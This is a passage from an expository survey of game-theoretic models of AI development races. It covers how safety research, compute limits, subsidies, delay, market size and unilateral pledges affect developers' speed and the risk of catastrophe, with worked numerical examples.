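| Safety yield doubled | 32% | 95% | 44% |
| Safety yield 25% lower | 86% | 95% | 89% |

The laboratories speed up after each improvement because, with better safety knowledge, another month of delay removes less danger. The faster race cancels between 26 and 34 per cent of the gain from a higher yield, and a similar proportion of the gain from a higher safety share.

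A lower yield from safety research also makes the laboratories race faster, because they gain less by waiting for it. Raising the yield from 75 per cent of the baseline to the baseline therefore slows the race, and risk falls by 14 percentage points rather than the 11 it would fall if the speed stayed the same.

Some compensation would remain without rivalry. If the laboratories set one research share jointly, a 25 per cent higher yield leads them to raise that share from 0.06 to 0.22 per cent. Risk still falls, from 5.8 to 4.9 per cent.

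Gan's results differ from those of Stafford and colleagues mainly because Gan's racers have less room to become more reckless. Gan's laboratories already race hard, and extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Raising the research share from 50 to 75 per cent shortens the takeoff period only from 18 to about 16 months. Gan also fixes the safety share, so a laboratory cannot respond to better safety research by doing less of it. In Stafford and colleagues' example, the states initially hold back only because deploying is dangerous. They choose between a few distinct versions, so a small improvement can make them switch from waiting to risking deployment.

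Making every version safer would not prevent the reversal in that example. If the risk fell from 25 to 12.5 per cent for a risky deployment and from 5 to 2.5 per cent for a safer one, both states would still switch to risky deployments, and the overall risk would rise from 3.7 to about 13 per cent.

Safety progress can also encourage caution directly. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a faster-rising safety threshold lets firms advance more quickly without danger, so they give up less speed by keeping to the safe pace. This widens the range of conditions under which both firms can sustain that pace and narrows the range in which racing is stable. But it never fully rules out racing when the hazard grows in proportion to how far capability exceeds the threshold. As the safe pace approaches full speed, a racing firm gains less on a cautious rival, but it also runs less risk because it rises above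 the threshold more slowly.

### More resources for each firm

Limits on computing power reduce what each firm can spend on both safety and speed. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but that the effect of those resources on the probability of doom once a firm reaches AGI changes sign at the critical market size, where firms stop expecting to gain from AGI. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can then spend more on both safety and capability.

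A simpler race than the one in the paper shows how the number of firms can matter. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety, and the probability that its AGI causes doom equals the share it puts into speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, while doom is worth −1 to every firm. Firms discount the future at 5 per cent a year. A firm that put everything into speed would take 20 years on average to reach AGI when resources are scarce, and two years if it had ten times as much.

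| Firms | Doom probability, scarce resources | Doom probability, ten times as much | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% | 42 years, falling to 4.7 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 27 years, falling to 2.7 |
| 5 | 26.7% | 28.2% | 15 years, falling to 1.4 |

The critical size here is three firms. At that size, each firm has a 25% chance of winning safely and faces a 25% chance of doom, so its expected payoff from AGI is zero.

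With two firms, AGI is worth having and the firms lose out by waiting for it. When resources are scarce, AGI is decades away, and both firms favour speed because they are impatient. Extra resources shorten the wait by themselves, so the firms can put a larger share of their resources into safety.

With five firms, each expects to lose from AGI and wants it to come later. A firm can postpone that loss for a long time by holding back when resources are scarce. When they are plentiful, its rivals will soon reach AGI whatever it does, so it gains little by holding back and puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

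A cap on each firm's computing power would delay AGI in every row. With five firms, the cap would also make AGI safer when it came, but with two, it would make AGI more dangerous. (The example leaves out any safety knowledge that the world gains during the delay.) A regulator who capped computing power in a crowded market and later merged the firms might therefore need to relax the cap. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and new capabilities.

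### The price of computing power

Governments can also tax or subsidize computing power to influence how much of it developers use. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. Three parameters determine how spending affects safety.

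- α measures how quickly safety improves with computing power spent on it.
- β measures how quickly performance improves with computing power spent on it.
- θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance rises.

For identical developers, more expensive computing power makes the race safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a developer uses c times as much computing power for both purposes, where c is greater than 1. Its odds of avoiding a disaster are multiplied by c raised to the power α − θβ, which improves safety only if α is greater than θβ.

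For example, suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and that a developer has an 80 per cent chance (odds of 4 to 1) of avoiding a disaster. If θ is 0.5, cheap computing power is helpful, because quadrupling the developer's computing power raises that chance to 85 per cent. If θ is 1.5, cheap computing power is dangerous, because the same increase makes the system more powerful faster than the developer learns to make it safe, and the chance falls to 74 per cent.

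The condition does not include the number of firms, which determines the sign in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. Jensen and colleagues' game has only one round, so firms cannot gain or lose by postponing AGI. A regulator relying on both models would need to know how the market's size compares with the critical size and how θ compares with α/β. Jensen and colleagues base their formula for performance on experiments with neural networks, but acknowledge that there is far less research on how safety improves with computing power.

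In the same model, a large enough subsidy to a single developer makes a disaster as unlikely as the government wants. The subsidised developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to neglect safety to win, and it has plenty of cheap computing power to use for safety. This result assumes that more performance helps a developer win but doesn't make the prize larger. A smaller subsidy can reduce safety, because the rival is still close enough to compete.

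A moderate subsidy to the more careful developer can backfire. Suppose one developer believes safety is harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Subsidising the careful developer is better than giving the same subsidy to its rival if their beliefs differ greatly, but it can be worse if they differ only somewhat. When every developer's system can cause a disaster, even a large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that the careful developer is the better one to subsidise.

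The result is similar when the careful developer is the one that would suffer more from a disaster. Subsidising it puts pressure on its less careful rival, which cuts corners to keep up. The careful developer's own safety spending may not be enough to offset this. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, it feels a little less pressure to cut corners, while the careful one still won't sacrifice much safety to compete. For many parameter values, subsidising the less careful developer is therefore safer.

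Jensen and colleagues reached these results by solving the model numerically for many combinations of parameters, so they call the results robust observations rather than theorems. They also note that every developer in the model wants to win and values safety only because a disaster would spoil the prize. The argument against subsidising a careful developer would not apply to one that cared only about safety.

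## Does slower development reduce risk?

A cap on computing power both delays AGI and changes how carefully firms build it, and some proposals aim specifically at delay. Delay lowers total risk in some models and raises it in others, depending largely on the balance between state risk and transition risk.

### Exposure and learning

A state risk lasts for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology (Goff 2025). Nuclear arsenals are an example, because every year they exist brings some chance of war. A transition risk comes from introducing a new technology and disappears once that technology is established (Goff 2025). The first nuclear test carried this kind of risk, because physicists had to work out beforehand whether it might ignite the atmosphere.

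Suppose that the AI systems now in use carry a 1 per cent hazard of catastrophe each month. A more advanced system would end that danger, but introducing it today would add 0.40 to cumulative hazard (a 33 per cent chance of catastrophe). Each year of safety research before its introduction halves the 0.40. The table gives the combined cumulative hazard from the current systems and the advanced one, for this case and three variations.

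| Months of delay | 1% a month, no learning | No monthly hazard, learning | 1% a month, learning | 3% a month, learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 24 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| 36 | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 1.13 |

Delay only adds exposure unless researchers learn during it. With learning, the first month of research lowers the danger of the step by about 2.2 percentage points, which makes the delay worthwhile if a month of exposure adds 1 point of risk, but not if it adds 3. At 1 per cent a month, further delay stops reducing the total risk after about 14 months, because little danger is left to remove. The example assumes that research does not make the systems already in use any safer. If it made them safer at the same rate, delay would keep lowering the total risk at 1 per cent a month, but would still raise it at 3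 per cent.

### The value of a month

Gan makes the same comparison for a takeoff made up of many small steps. The "value of a month" is how much cumulative hazard falls when research slows enough to end the takeoff one month later. It equals the hazard removed by reaching each capability level with more safety knowledge, minus the hazard added by spending longer at each level. In the baseline, where the takeoff lasts 18 months, the first term is 10.8 per cent a month and the second is 2.6 per cent, so the value is about 8.3 per cent (the figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding).

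If takeoff lasts 9 months and the overall probability of catastrophe is still 75 per cent, each month of exposure is more dangerous. The exposure part rises to 6.4 per cent while the knowledge part barely changes, so the value of a month falls to about 4.6 per cent. Laboratories therefore have less reason to slow down when development is fast. If competition for the prize is unchanged, they put 95 per cent of their computing power into research in a 9-month takeoff, compared with 33 per cent in a 36-month one.

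The first months of delay reduce risk the most. A common rule that postpones the end by 12 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, which removes about 6 per cent of hazard per month. Another 39 months lower it to 6 per cent, but remove only about 1.5 per cent of hazard per month. Large cuts in research cause little delay. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 per cent lengthens the takeoff only from 18 to 22 months, because a slower laboratory has more computing power by the time it reaches the later levels.

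Delay can increase risk even when safety knowledge is growing. Gan proves that an extra month adds risk if the state hazard is the same at every capability level, steps carry no danger, and safety knowledge grows at a constant rate. The danger then depends only on the date, so a slower laboratory faces the same danger as a faster one, plus that of some extra months at the end. For example, with an initial hazard of 5 per cent a month and Gan's baseline rate of learning, one more month at the end of an 18-month takeoff adds a risk of about 1.1 per cent. Delay helps only if it also postpones something more dangerous, such as a risky step or a more capable system.

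Without safety learning, only the exposure part remains. In Gan's calibrated model, the value of a month of delay is then negative at every research share, and laboratories would not slow down, whether racing or under a common rule. The case for delay in this model therefore depends on safety research continuing at its usual pace while capability research slows.

The timing of the delay also matters. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent, and sets the rate of learning to produce that effect. But the formulas also imply how a one-month pause at other points would change cumulative hazard, if computing power also stopped growing during the pause.

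| When the pause begins | Danger during the pause | Later danger removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the takeoff | 0.002 | 0.114 | −0.112 |
| Month 15, halfway up the capability scale | 0.051 | 0.086 | −0.035 |
| Just before the end | 0.573 | 0 | +0.573 |

From about month 16, any pause adds risk. This result depends heavily on Gan's assumption that the danger ends with the takeoff, perhaps because a very capable AI that is still under control can help align its successors. If the finished system remained dangerous, stopping just before completing it would look much better.

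### Economic growth and existential risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) takes a more favourable view of speed. It examines how faster technological progress in general affects the probability that a catastrophe ever destroys civilisation. If there is only state risk, faster progress lowers that probability because the world spends less time at each level of technology. For example, shortening a dangerous period from 100 years to 50, with the same hazard each year, halves the exposure. The risk may still rise in the short run because the dangerous period starts sooner.

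Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that richer societies give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as wealth grows, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth would then bring the safer period sooner. In their 2024 version, acceleration typically raises risk only if policy fails badly enough or if the acceleration itself creates enough danger.

Transition risk weakens the case for speed. This account comes from *Strategy* (2026), an essay that applies the paper to business decisions and quotes its treatment of this case. Running dangerous experiments sooner does not change their total risk, while permanent stagnation avoids some of them. But faster growth raises transition risk if the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, meaning that doubling the rate more than doubles the hazard per month.

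Suppose the world needs 100 experiments to reach safety. The state hazard is 0.4 per cent a month, and experiments add 0.1 per cent a month times the square of the number run each month.

- One experiment a month takes 100 months, with a cumulative hazard of 0.50.
- Two a month take 50 months, with a cumulative hazard of 0.40.
- Four a month take 25 months, with a cumulative hazard of 0.50 again.

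Two a month is the safest rate. If there were no state hazard, the totals would be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40, so slower development would always be safer. In the December 2025 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

This is compatible with Gan's case for slower capability research. The acceleration in the 2024 paper applies equally to all sectors, so it also speeds up safety technology. In Gan's model, capability research slows while safety research continues. A recession that slowed both would resemble a slowdown in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model more than Gan's common rule.

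### Short and long races

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) find in *To regulate or not* that the length of a race can reverse the advice on regulation. In their basic model, two developers need W rounds of safe work to win a prize B. They also share a market worth b in each round. Safe work costs c per round, and unsafe work is s times as fast. An unsafe developer has a probability p of a setback that wipes out all its gains. In each round, it also has a probability d of being exposed and earning nothing for that round.

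Developers can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe. A conditionally safe developer starts safe and then copies its rival's last move. The main examples use B = 10,000, b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

In a race of 100 rounds, the prize is worth 100 per round, so income from the market hardly matters. If two safe developers share a prize B over W rounds, each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers finish s times as quickly, but each loses its share with probability p, so each earns (1 − p)sB/(2W) per round on average. Both do better if both are safe when p is greater than 1 − 1/s, or 33 per cent in the example. But an unsafe developer racing a safe one does not have to share the prize, so both may choose to be unsafe even when they would prefer that both were safe.

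To predict what they do, Han and colleagues replace Nash equilibrium with imitation dynamics, which describe how strategies spread through a population.

1. Each of 100 developers earns an average payoff from races against the others.
2. A developer compares its payoff with that of another developer chosen at random. It copies the other's strategy with probability 1/[1 + exp(−βg)], where g is the other's payoff minus its own and β is the strength of imitation. If β is 0.1, a rival that earns 10 more is copied 73 per cent of the time.
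3. Very occasionally, a developer tries a strategy at random. That strategy either dies out or takes over.
4. The prediction is the share of time that the population spends using each strategy in the long run.

Imitation tends to favour whichever of two strategies earns more against a rival equally likely to use either. In the short race, that strategy is safety if p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 78 per cent.

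| Probability of a setback | Better for developers | Favoured by imitation | Penalties for unsafe development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Hold back beneficial innovation |
| 33–78% | Safe | Unsafe | Can raise welfare |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Not needed |

Nash equilibrium analysis is less conclusive. If only the prize matters, the best reply to an unsafe developer is always to be unsafe too, so racing without precautions is an equilibrium at every p below 1. Mutual safety is also an equilibrium when p is above 67 per cent, but imitation favours the safe equilibrium only when p is above 78 per cent. With five developers, this second threshold rises to 94 per cent because a single unsafe developer can beat all the safe ones.

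The advice changes in a race of a million rounds, where the prize is worth only 0.01 per round and developers care mainly about the market. If d is 0.5, imitation favours both safe strategies over unsafe development once p is above 17 per cent, but safety is better for the developers only above 33 per cent. Between those values, developers are too cautious. At p = 25 per cent, for example, two safe developers each earn 1 per round, while two unsafe ones would each earn 1.125, or 1.5 without monitoring. Han and colleagues therefore recommend less monitoring and more risk-taking in this region.

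The paper describes this as promoting speedy innovation, but speed does not affect its welfare condition for long races. Two equally fast developers split the same market however fast they are, and they gain from being unsafe only by saving the cost of precautions. The paper also measures welfare as the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to everyone else. That harm could make unsafe development undesirable even when p is low.

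### Who competes with whom

In the basic model, any developer can race or copy any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places developers in a network where each races and copies only its neighbours. The results barely change if every developer has four neighbours on a square grid.

The results change much more in scale-free networks, where a few hubs have many connections and most developers have few. In short races, unsafe development becomes less common in the region where it lowers welfare, though some need for regulation remains. In long races, hubs encourage risk-taking where it is beneficial, but sometimes also where it is not. These effects nearly vanish when the simulations divide each developer's payoff by its number of neighbours, so they seem to depend on hubs earning more by taking part in more races.

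Regulating a few hubs, the developers with the most connections, can change how the whole population behaves. Cimpeanu and colleagues model races in which some hubs always develop safely. In short races, this greatly reduces unsafe development where safety is desirable and does less to slow innovation where it is not. In long races, making only the largest hub safe usually leads all the other developers to become safe, even where they would earn more by taking risks.

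### When uncertainty makes rivals rush

A different argument for delay comes from real options theory, which studies investments an investor can postpone but not undo. Suppose an investor can pay 100 today for a technology worth 110. Next year it will be worth either 180 or 40, with equal probability. Investing today gains 10 on average, while waiting gains 40 because the investor can choose not to invest if the value falls. If the possible values were 120 and 100, waiting would gain only 10, the same as investing today, so greater uncertainty is a reason to wait.

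A rival that might invest first and take everything can remove this reason to wait. If the rival is more than 75 per cent likely to do so during the year, waiting is worth less than 10 and the investor should rush. Competition therefore reverses the advice only if the fear of losing the opportunity outweighs the value of learning more. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, notes that Weeds found the opposite in a 2002 study of research races, where both rivals can hold back if there is enough uncertainty.

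Tan's own model concerns a race to deploy AGI. An AGI worth V costs I to deploy and is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. The follower receives a share S of the value. The payoffs are as follows:

- Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/[(1 − 2S)π], however large D is. But leading has a positive expected payoff only if V is above [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π]. Tan calls the values of V between these thresholds the "suicide region".

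Suppose that I is 10, D is 100, π is 0.5 and the winner takes everything. The region then runs from 20 to 120. At V = 60 the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 50, so each would rather lead, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Doubling D extends the region to 220 without making anyone more cautious. (Tan's formula for the region's width subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order, but the conclusion that it grows with D is correct.)

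More safety research would help both players. If π rose to 0.9, the region would shrink to between about 11 and 22, and the leader at V = 60 would expect to gain 34. Neither player waits for that research, because each assumes its rival will deploy if it does not. If waiting kept a player safe, as in a nuclear stand-off with a credible threat of retaliation, the threshold for acting would be 120 and would rise with D.

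Tan lets V fluctuate at random, but neither threshold depends on how much it fluctuates, because both come from comparing payoffs at the moment of deployment and leave out the value of the option to wait. The model therefore does not show that uncertainty about V speeds up the race.

The cancellation is also exact only if both players' systems are equally safe. Tan considers a player that believes its own system is safer than its rival's, which gives it an extra reason to go first. If it puts its own chance of safety at 50 per cent and its rival's at 40, then under the formulas it would lead at any positive V in the example above. If it puts its rival's chance at 60 per cent instead, it would lead only when V is above 40. A larger D would make a player keener to deploy if it thinks its own system is safer, and more willing to wait if it thinks its rival's is.

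## When one racer slows down, do its rivals slow down too?

A developer that slows down alone makes its own work less dangerous. Its rivals may then slow down too, which adds to the benefit, or speed up, which undoes part of it. In a race model, their response depends on how the slowdown changes what they gain by going faster.

### Strategic complements and substitutes

Suppose two developers choose speeds x₁ and x₂, and the first developer's payoff is u(x₁, x₂). Its marginal payoff, ∂u/∂x₁, is what it gains from a little more speed. The cross-partial derivative, ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂, measures how that gain changes when the rival speeds up. The developers' speeds are strategic complements if the cross-partial is positive for both of them, and strategic substitutes if it is negative for both.

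*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983; journal version 1985) introduced the distinction between a rival's effect on a firm's total profit and its effect on the firm's marginal profit. A more aggressive rival usually reduces a firm's total profit, but the firm's response depends only on whether the rival's aggression raises or lowers the extra profit the firm would make by becoming more aggressive itself.

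A reaction curve shows a developer's best reply to each choice its rival could make. With the rival's speed on the horizontal axis and the developer's best reply on the vertical axis, the curve slopes upwards if the two speeds are complements and downwards if they are substitutes. If the slope is 0.5 and the rival slows by 10 units, the developer slows by 5. If the slope is −0.5, the developer speeds up by 5. Measuring caution instead of speed reverses both scales and leaves the slope unchanged, so a developer responds to a rival's increased caution by becoming more cautious exactly when it responds to a rival's increased speed by speeding up.

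Bulow and colleagues show that prices and quantities can each be strategic complements or substitutes, depending on demand, although economists often treat prices as complements and quantities as substitutes. Prices are complements when demand is linear, and quantities are complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1 per cent price rise always cuts sales by the same percentage. Whether choices are complements or substitutes can reverse a prediction about investment. Under strategic complements, firms underinvest in fixed costs, whereas earlier studies had emphasised that established firms build excess capacity for strategic reasons.

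### Predicting a direction without formulas

Economists can often work out the direction of an effect from complementarity alone, using a method called monotone comparative statics. Yildiz (2010) observes in *14.126 Lecture Notes on Supermodular Games* that when economists can say how an outcome varies with a parameter, it is often because they have assumed complementarity.

The basic condition is increasing differences. A payoff f(x, t), where x is a choice and t a parameter, has increasing differences if, whenever x′ > x and t′ > t,

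f(x′, t′) − f(x, t′) ≥ f(x′, t) − f(x, t).

The gain from moving to a higher choice then never falls as the parameter rises. If f is smooth, this condition holds exactly when its cross-partial derivative is never negative.

*Supermodularity* (Yildiz, 2024) presents the general form of Topkis's theorem, which implies that the highest and lowest best choices never fall when t rises. When the choice is a single number, the proof for the highest best choice is short.

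1. Let x be the highest best choice at t. It does at least as well there as any lower choice.
2. By increasing differences, its advantage over each lower choice is at least as large at t′.
3. So x still does at least as well as every lower choice at t′, and some best choice at t′ is therefore no lower than x.

If players choose several things at once, it must also be true that when a player increases one of them, that player's gain from increasing another does not fall. Games that meet these conditions are called supermodular.

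In 1990, Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, and separately Xavier Vives, applied this reasoning to equilibria. The result assumes that choices are bounded, that payoffs are continuous, and that each player's payoff has increasing differences between its own choice and the others' choices, and between its own choice and t. The game then has a highest and a lowest equilibrium, and neither falls when t rises.

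A formula in *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) explains why. The formula uses every combination of choices to which the players' highest best replies are at least as high as the choices themselves. The highest equilibrium is the upper limit of these combinations. A rise in t raises the best replies, so every combination that qualified before still qualifies, and the upper limit cannot fall. A mirror-image argument shows that the lowest equilibrium cannot fall either.

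The theorem does not require a particular formula for the payoffs, smooth functions or a single equilibrium. But it covers only the highest and lowest equilibria and does not determine which equilibrium the players choose.

### What complementarity cannot settle

Under strategic substitutes, a change that encourages everyone to go faster can leave someone slower. Suppose a subsidy would make player 1 speed up by 2 units and player 2 by 10 if neither expected the other to react. Once they adjust to each other, how much each player speeds up or slows down depends on the slope of the reaction curves.

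| Slope of each reaction curve | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 (complements) | +9.3 | +14.7 | +24 |
| −0.5 (substitutes) | −4 | +12 | +8 |

In the second row, the subsidy's direct effect is to make player 1 speed up a little, but its strategic effect is the opposite, because player 2's much larger increase gives player 1 a stronger reason to slow down. The sign of the net effect on player 1's speed therefore depends on which effect is larger.

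With two players, reversing one player's scale partly solves the problem. If "more" for that player means slower, substitutes become complements, and the theorem covers changes that push one player to speed up and the other to slow down. According to slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, this works for two firms that choose quantities under linear demand but fails for more general oligopolies. With three players, reversing player 1's scale corrects its relations with players 2 and 3, but players 2 and 3 are still substitutes for each other.

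In the table, the total rises even though player 1's speed falls. *Aggregate Comparative Statics* (Acemoglu and Jensen, 2013) builds on this kind of regularity in aggregative games, where a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and on some aggregate of everyone's choices, such as the sum. Tullock's contest is an example, because a contestant's payoff depends only on its own spending and the total. When choices are strategic substitutes, a change that encourages one player alone raises that player's choice and lowers the combined choices of the others. Under suitable conditions on the payoffs, encouraging any of the players raises the aggregate. If every developer's haste adds to the danger, a regulator may need to predict only the aggregate.

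All these theorems are about players' choices, not the disaster risk that results from them. For example, in the first AI race model with private information, adding a rival makes a team of any given capability less careful but can still lower the risk of disaster.

### Caution in the two-state contest

The two-state contest of Emery-Xu and colleagues is simple enough to work out the response exactly. Let F be state i's chance of winning, which depends on both states' capabilities and safety levels, and let e be enmity. If each state knows the other's capability, state i's expected payoff is

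sᵢF + (1 − e)sⱼ(1 − F).

1. A little more safety helps in the races that state i wins, which is worth F per unit. It also lowers the chance of winning by mF(1 − F), where m is decisiveness, and each race lost this way costs sᵢ − (1 − e)sⱼ. The marginal payoff of safety is therefore F − mF(1 − F)[sᵢ − (1 − e)sⱼ].
2. At a best reply between 0 and 1, the marginal payoff is zero, so m(1 − F)[sᵢ − (1 − e)sⱼ] = 1.
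3. Differentiating the marginal payoff with respect to the rival's safety, and using step 2, gives a cross-partial of mF(1 − F)[(1 − e) + F/(1 − F)].

This is positive, so each state is more careful when it expects the other to be careful. The term 1 − e appears because losing to a careful rival is less bad. The term F/(1 − F), which is state i's odds of winning, appears because a careful rival is slower and easier to beat, so state i has less need to give up safety for speed.

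The slope of the reaction curve is 1 − e(1 − F), which is never more than 1. For evenly matched states with e = 0.9, it is 0.55. (Far from a best reply the cross-partial can be negative, so the game is not strictly supermodular. Best replies still rise, because a more careful rival can turn the marginal payoff from negative to positive but never the reverse. Milgrom and Chris Shannon showed in 1994 that a condition of this kind is enough.)

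Lower enmity raises the marginal payoff of safety for both states, so both become more careful whatever the gap between them. Complementarity makes the effect larger, because each state responds to the other's added safety by adding more of its own. For level states at m = 6, lowering enmity (e) from 0.9 to 0.8 would raise one state's safety by about 2 percentage points if its rival's safety stayed fixed. Once both have adjusted, each state's safety is nearly 5 points higher.

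The theorem gives no such answer for decisiveness. If both safety levels stay fixed, a more decisive race makes a state want less safety when its chance of winning is below about 78 per cent, and more safety when its chance is higher. Greater decisiveness therefore pushes a strong leader and a weak laggard in opposite directions.

Now suppose one of two evenly matched states can bind itself to a safety level before the other chooses. With m = 6 and e = 0.9, both would otherwise choose 0.37.

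| Safety of the state that commits | Rival's reply | Risk if the rival did not react | Risk after its reply | Payoff of the state that commits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 (no pledge) | 0.37 | 63% | 63% | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 58% | 46% | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.65 | 60% | 30% | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 62% | 15% | 0.30 |

When the rival responds to full restraint, both states gain, even though the restrained state wins less than a quarter of the time. Almost all the benefit comes from that response. Without it, the restrained state would nearly always lose to a careless rival, and the risk would barely change.

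The pledge has to be binding, because once the rival has chosen a safety level of 0.80, the first state could raise its payoff from 0.30 to 0.49 by lowering its own level to about 0.66. A rival that expected this would choose a level below 0.80.

### How a fourth laboratory changes the response

In Gan's model, when one laboratory slows down, its rivals may speed up or slow down. Each laboratory's research adds its own amount to cumulative hazard, so one laboratory's slowdown doesn't change how much danger another adds by speeding up. It affects rivals only by improving their odds of winning the commercial prize.

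Let p be a laboratory's chance of winning the prize Π, let B be the business it keeps in any case, and let κ be the contest's decisiveness. Arriving a month earlier raises its expected payoff, through better odds of the prize, by the proportion

κΠp(1 − p)/(B + Πp).

Better odds change this gain in two ways. The denominator grows, so the laboratory has more to lose and the extra prize money matters less. The term p(1 − p) also changes, rising until p reaches one half and falling after that, because a head start moves the odds most when p is near one half. With two evenly matched laboratories, p starts at one half, so both changes encourage the rival to slow down. With many laboratories, p starts low, so the second change can outweigh the first and encourage the rival to speed up.

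Gan finds that when one of N laboratories in a nearly symmetric race slows down, its rivals slow down too if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to the value of the business, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. For rivals to slow down, the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business with three laboratories, 8 times with four and 15 times with five. With two laboratories, any prize is large enough.

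In the baseline, the prize is worth exactly three times the business. The following figures come from applying Gan's formula to a case where one laboratory gives up the prize entirely while the others stay level.

| Laboratories | Each rival's chance of the prize | Gain from arriving a month earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, rising to 100% | 2.25%, falling to 0 |
| 3 | 33%, rising to 50% | 2.50%, falling to 2.25% |
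| 4 | 25%, rising to 33% | 2.41%, rising to 2.50% |
| 5 | 20%, rising to 25% | 2.25%, rising to 2.41% |

With three laboratories, the model is exactly at the boundary between rivals slowing down and speeding up. If one laboratory slows slightly, the other two do not respond, but if it slows a lot, they slow too. With four laboratories, the rivals have a slight incentive to speed up when one slows. In the main version of the model they cannot, because all four already race at the 95 per cent limit. If each laboratory instead adds a fixed hazard, the four race below the limit, and when one slows, the other three would speed up to a research share of 50 per cent.

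Even when rivals slow down, they may do so only slightly. Gan calculates the equilibrium when one of three laboratories limits its research and the other two respond. If no laboratory limits its research, the research share is 50 per cent and the probability of catastrophe is 75 per cent.

| Restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one laboratory restrained | Risk if all follow the same limit |
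|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

If one of the three laboratories slows down, it achieves only 27 to 30 per cent of what a common limit would, which is less than its one-third share of the industry. A voluntary pledge by all three to keep to a pace of 0.06 per cent would not last, because at that pace further delay removes so little danger that each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

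### Favourites and underdogs

A rival's response also depends on which racer slows down. *Strategic Behavior in Contests* (Dixit, 1987) shows this for a contest in which one player can commit to its effort before the other chooses. A favourite, who is more likely than not to win, gains by committing to more effort than it otherwise would, while an underdog gains by committing to less.

Tullock's contest shows why. If a rival spends Y, the best reply for a contestant that values the prize at V is to spend √(VY) − Y, which rises with Y up to V/4 and then falls. Near the equilibrium, the favourite spends more if the underdog does (its reaction curve slopes upwards), but the underdog spends less if the favourite spends more (its curve slopes downwards). The results for valuations of 100 and 40 are as follows.

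| Who commits first | Favourite's effort | Underdog's effort | Favourite's payoff | Underdog's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20.4 | 8.2 | 51 | 3.3 |
| Underdog | 16 | 4 | 64 | 4 |
| Favourite | 40 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

When the underdog commits to less effort, the favourite also cuts its effort and both gain. But if the favourite committed to halving its effort to 10.2, the underdog would increase its own from 8.2 to 10. The favourite prefers to commit to enough effort to keep the underdog out, which raises total effort from 28.6 to 40.

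In Tullock's contest with two identical contestants, each one's best choice of effort is at its peak, so neither responds to a small change by the other. With three, if one cuts its effort slightly, each of the others raises its own by about a fifth of the cut. Adding a third contestant therefore creates a partly offsetting response where there was none, as adding a fourth laboratory does in Gan's model. But Tullock's contest has no shared disaster, so contestants care about a rival's recklessness only because it affects their own chance of winning.

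A similar split can appear in the two-state contest when the loser's work is dangerous too. If both states' safety levels count equally, the cross-partial has the same sign as F − 1/2. A state that is likely to win then becomes more cautious when its rival does, while a state that is likely to lose becomes less cautious. Whether every racer responds to caution with more caution therefore depends on the risk function as well as the contest.

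### What a pledge by one developer can achieve

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, if one company convincingly commits to more safety and slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can be better off.

The size of the response matters as much as its direction. In the simplified version of their race from the section on computing power, two firms with scarce resources each put 23.9 per cent of them into speed. If one commits to 10 per cent, the other drops only to 22.9 per cent. The probability of doom falls to 18.9 per cent, but the committed firm's expected payoff falls by more than half because it is much less likely to win. A small cut, to 23 per cent, would raise its payoff by less than half of one per cent. Speeds are complements in this example, yet a self-interested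 firm would pledge almost no reduction. In the two-state contest above, the reaction curve is much steeper, so a state gains by committing to full restraint.

The level of danger also affects how soon a rival follows. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both indicated they would favour a pause if all their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses these remarks to motivate a model in which each of two firms decides when to stop development for good. When the hazard is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the hazard is high, a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops.

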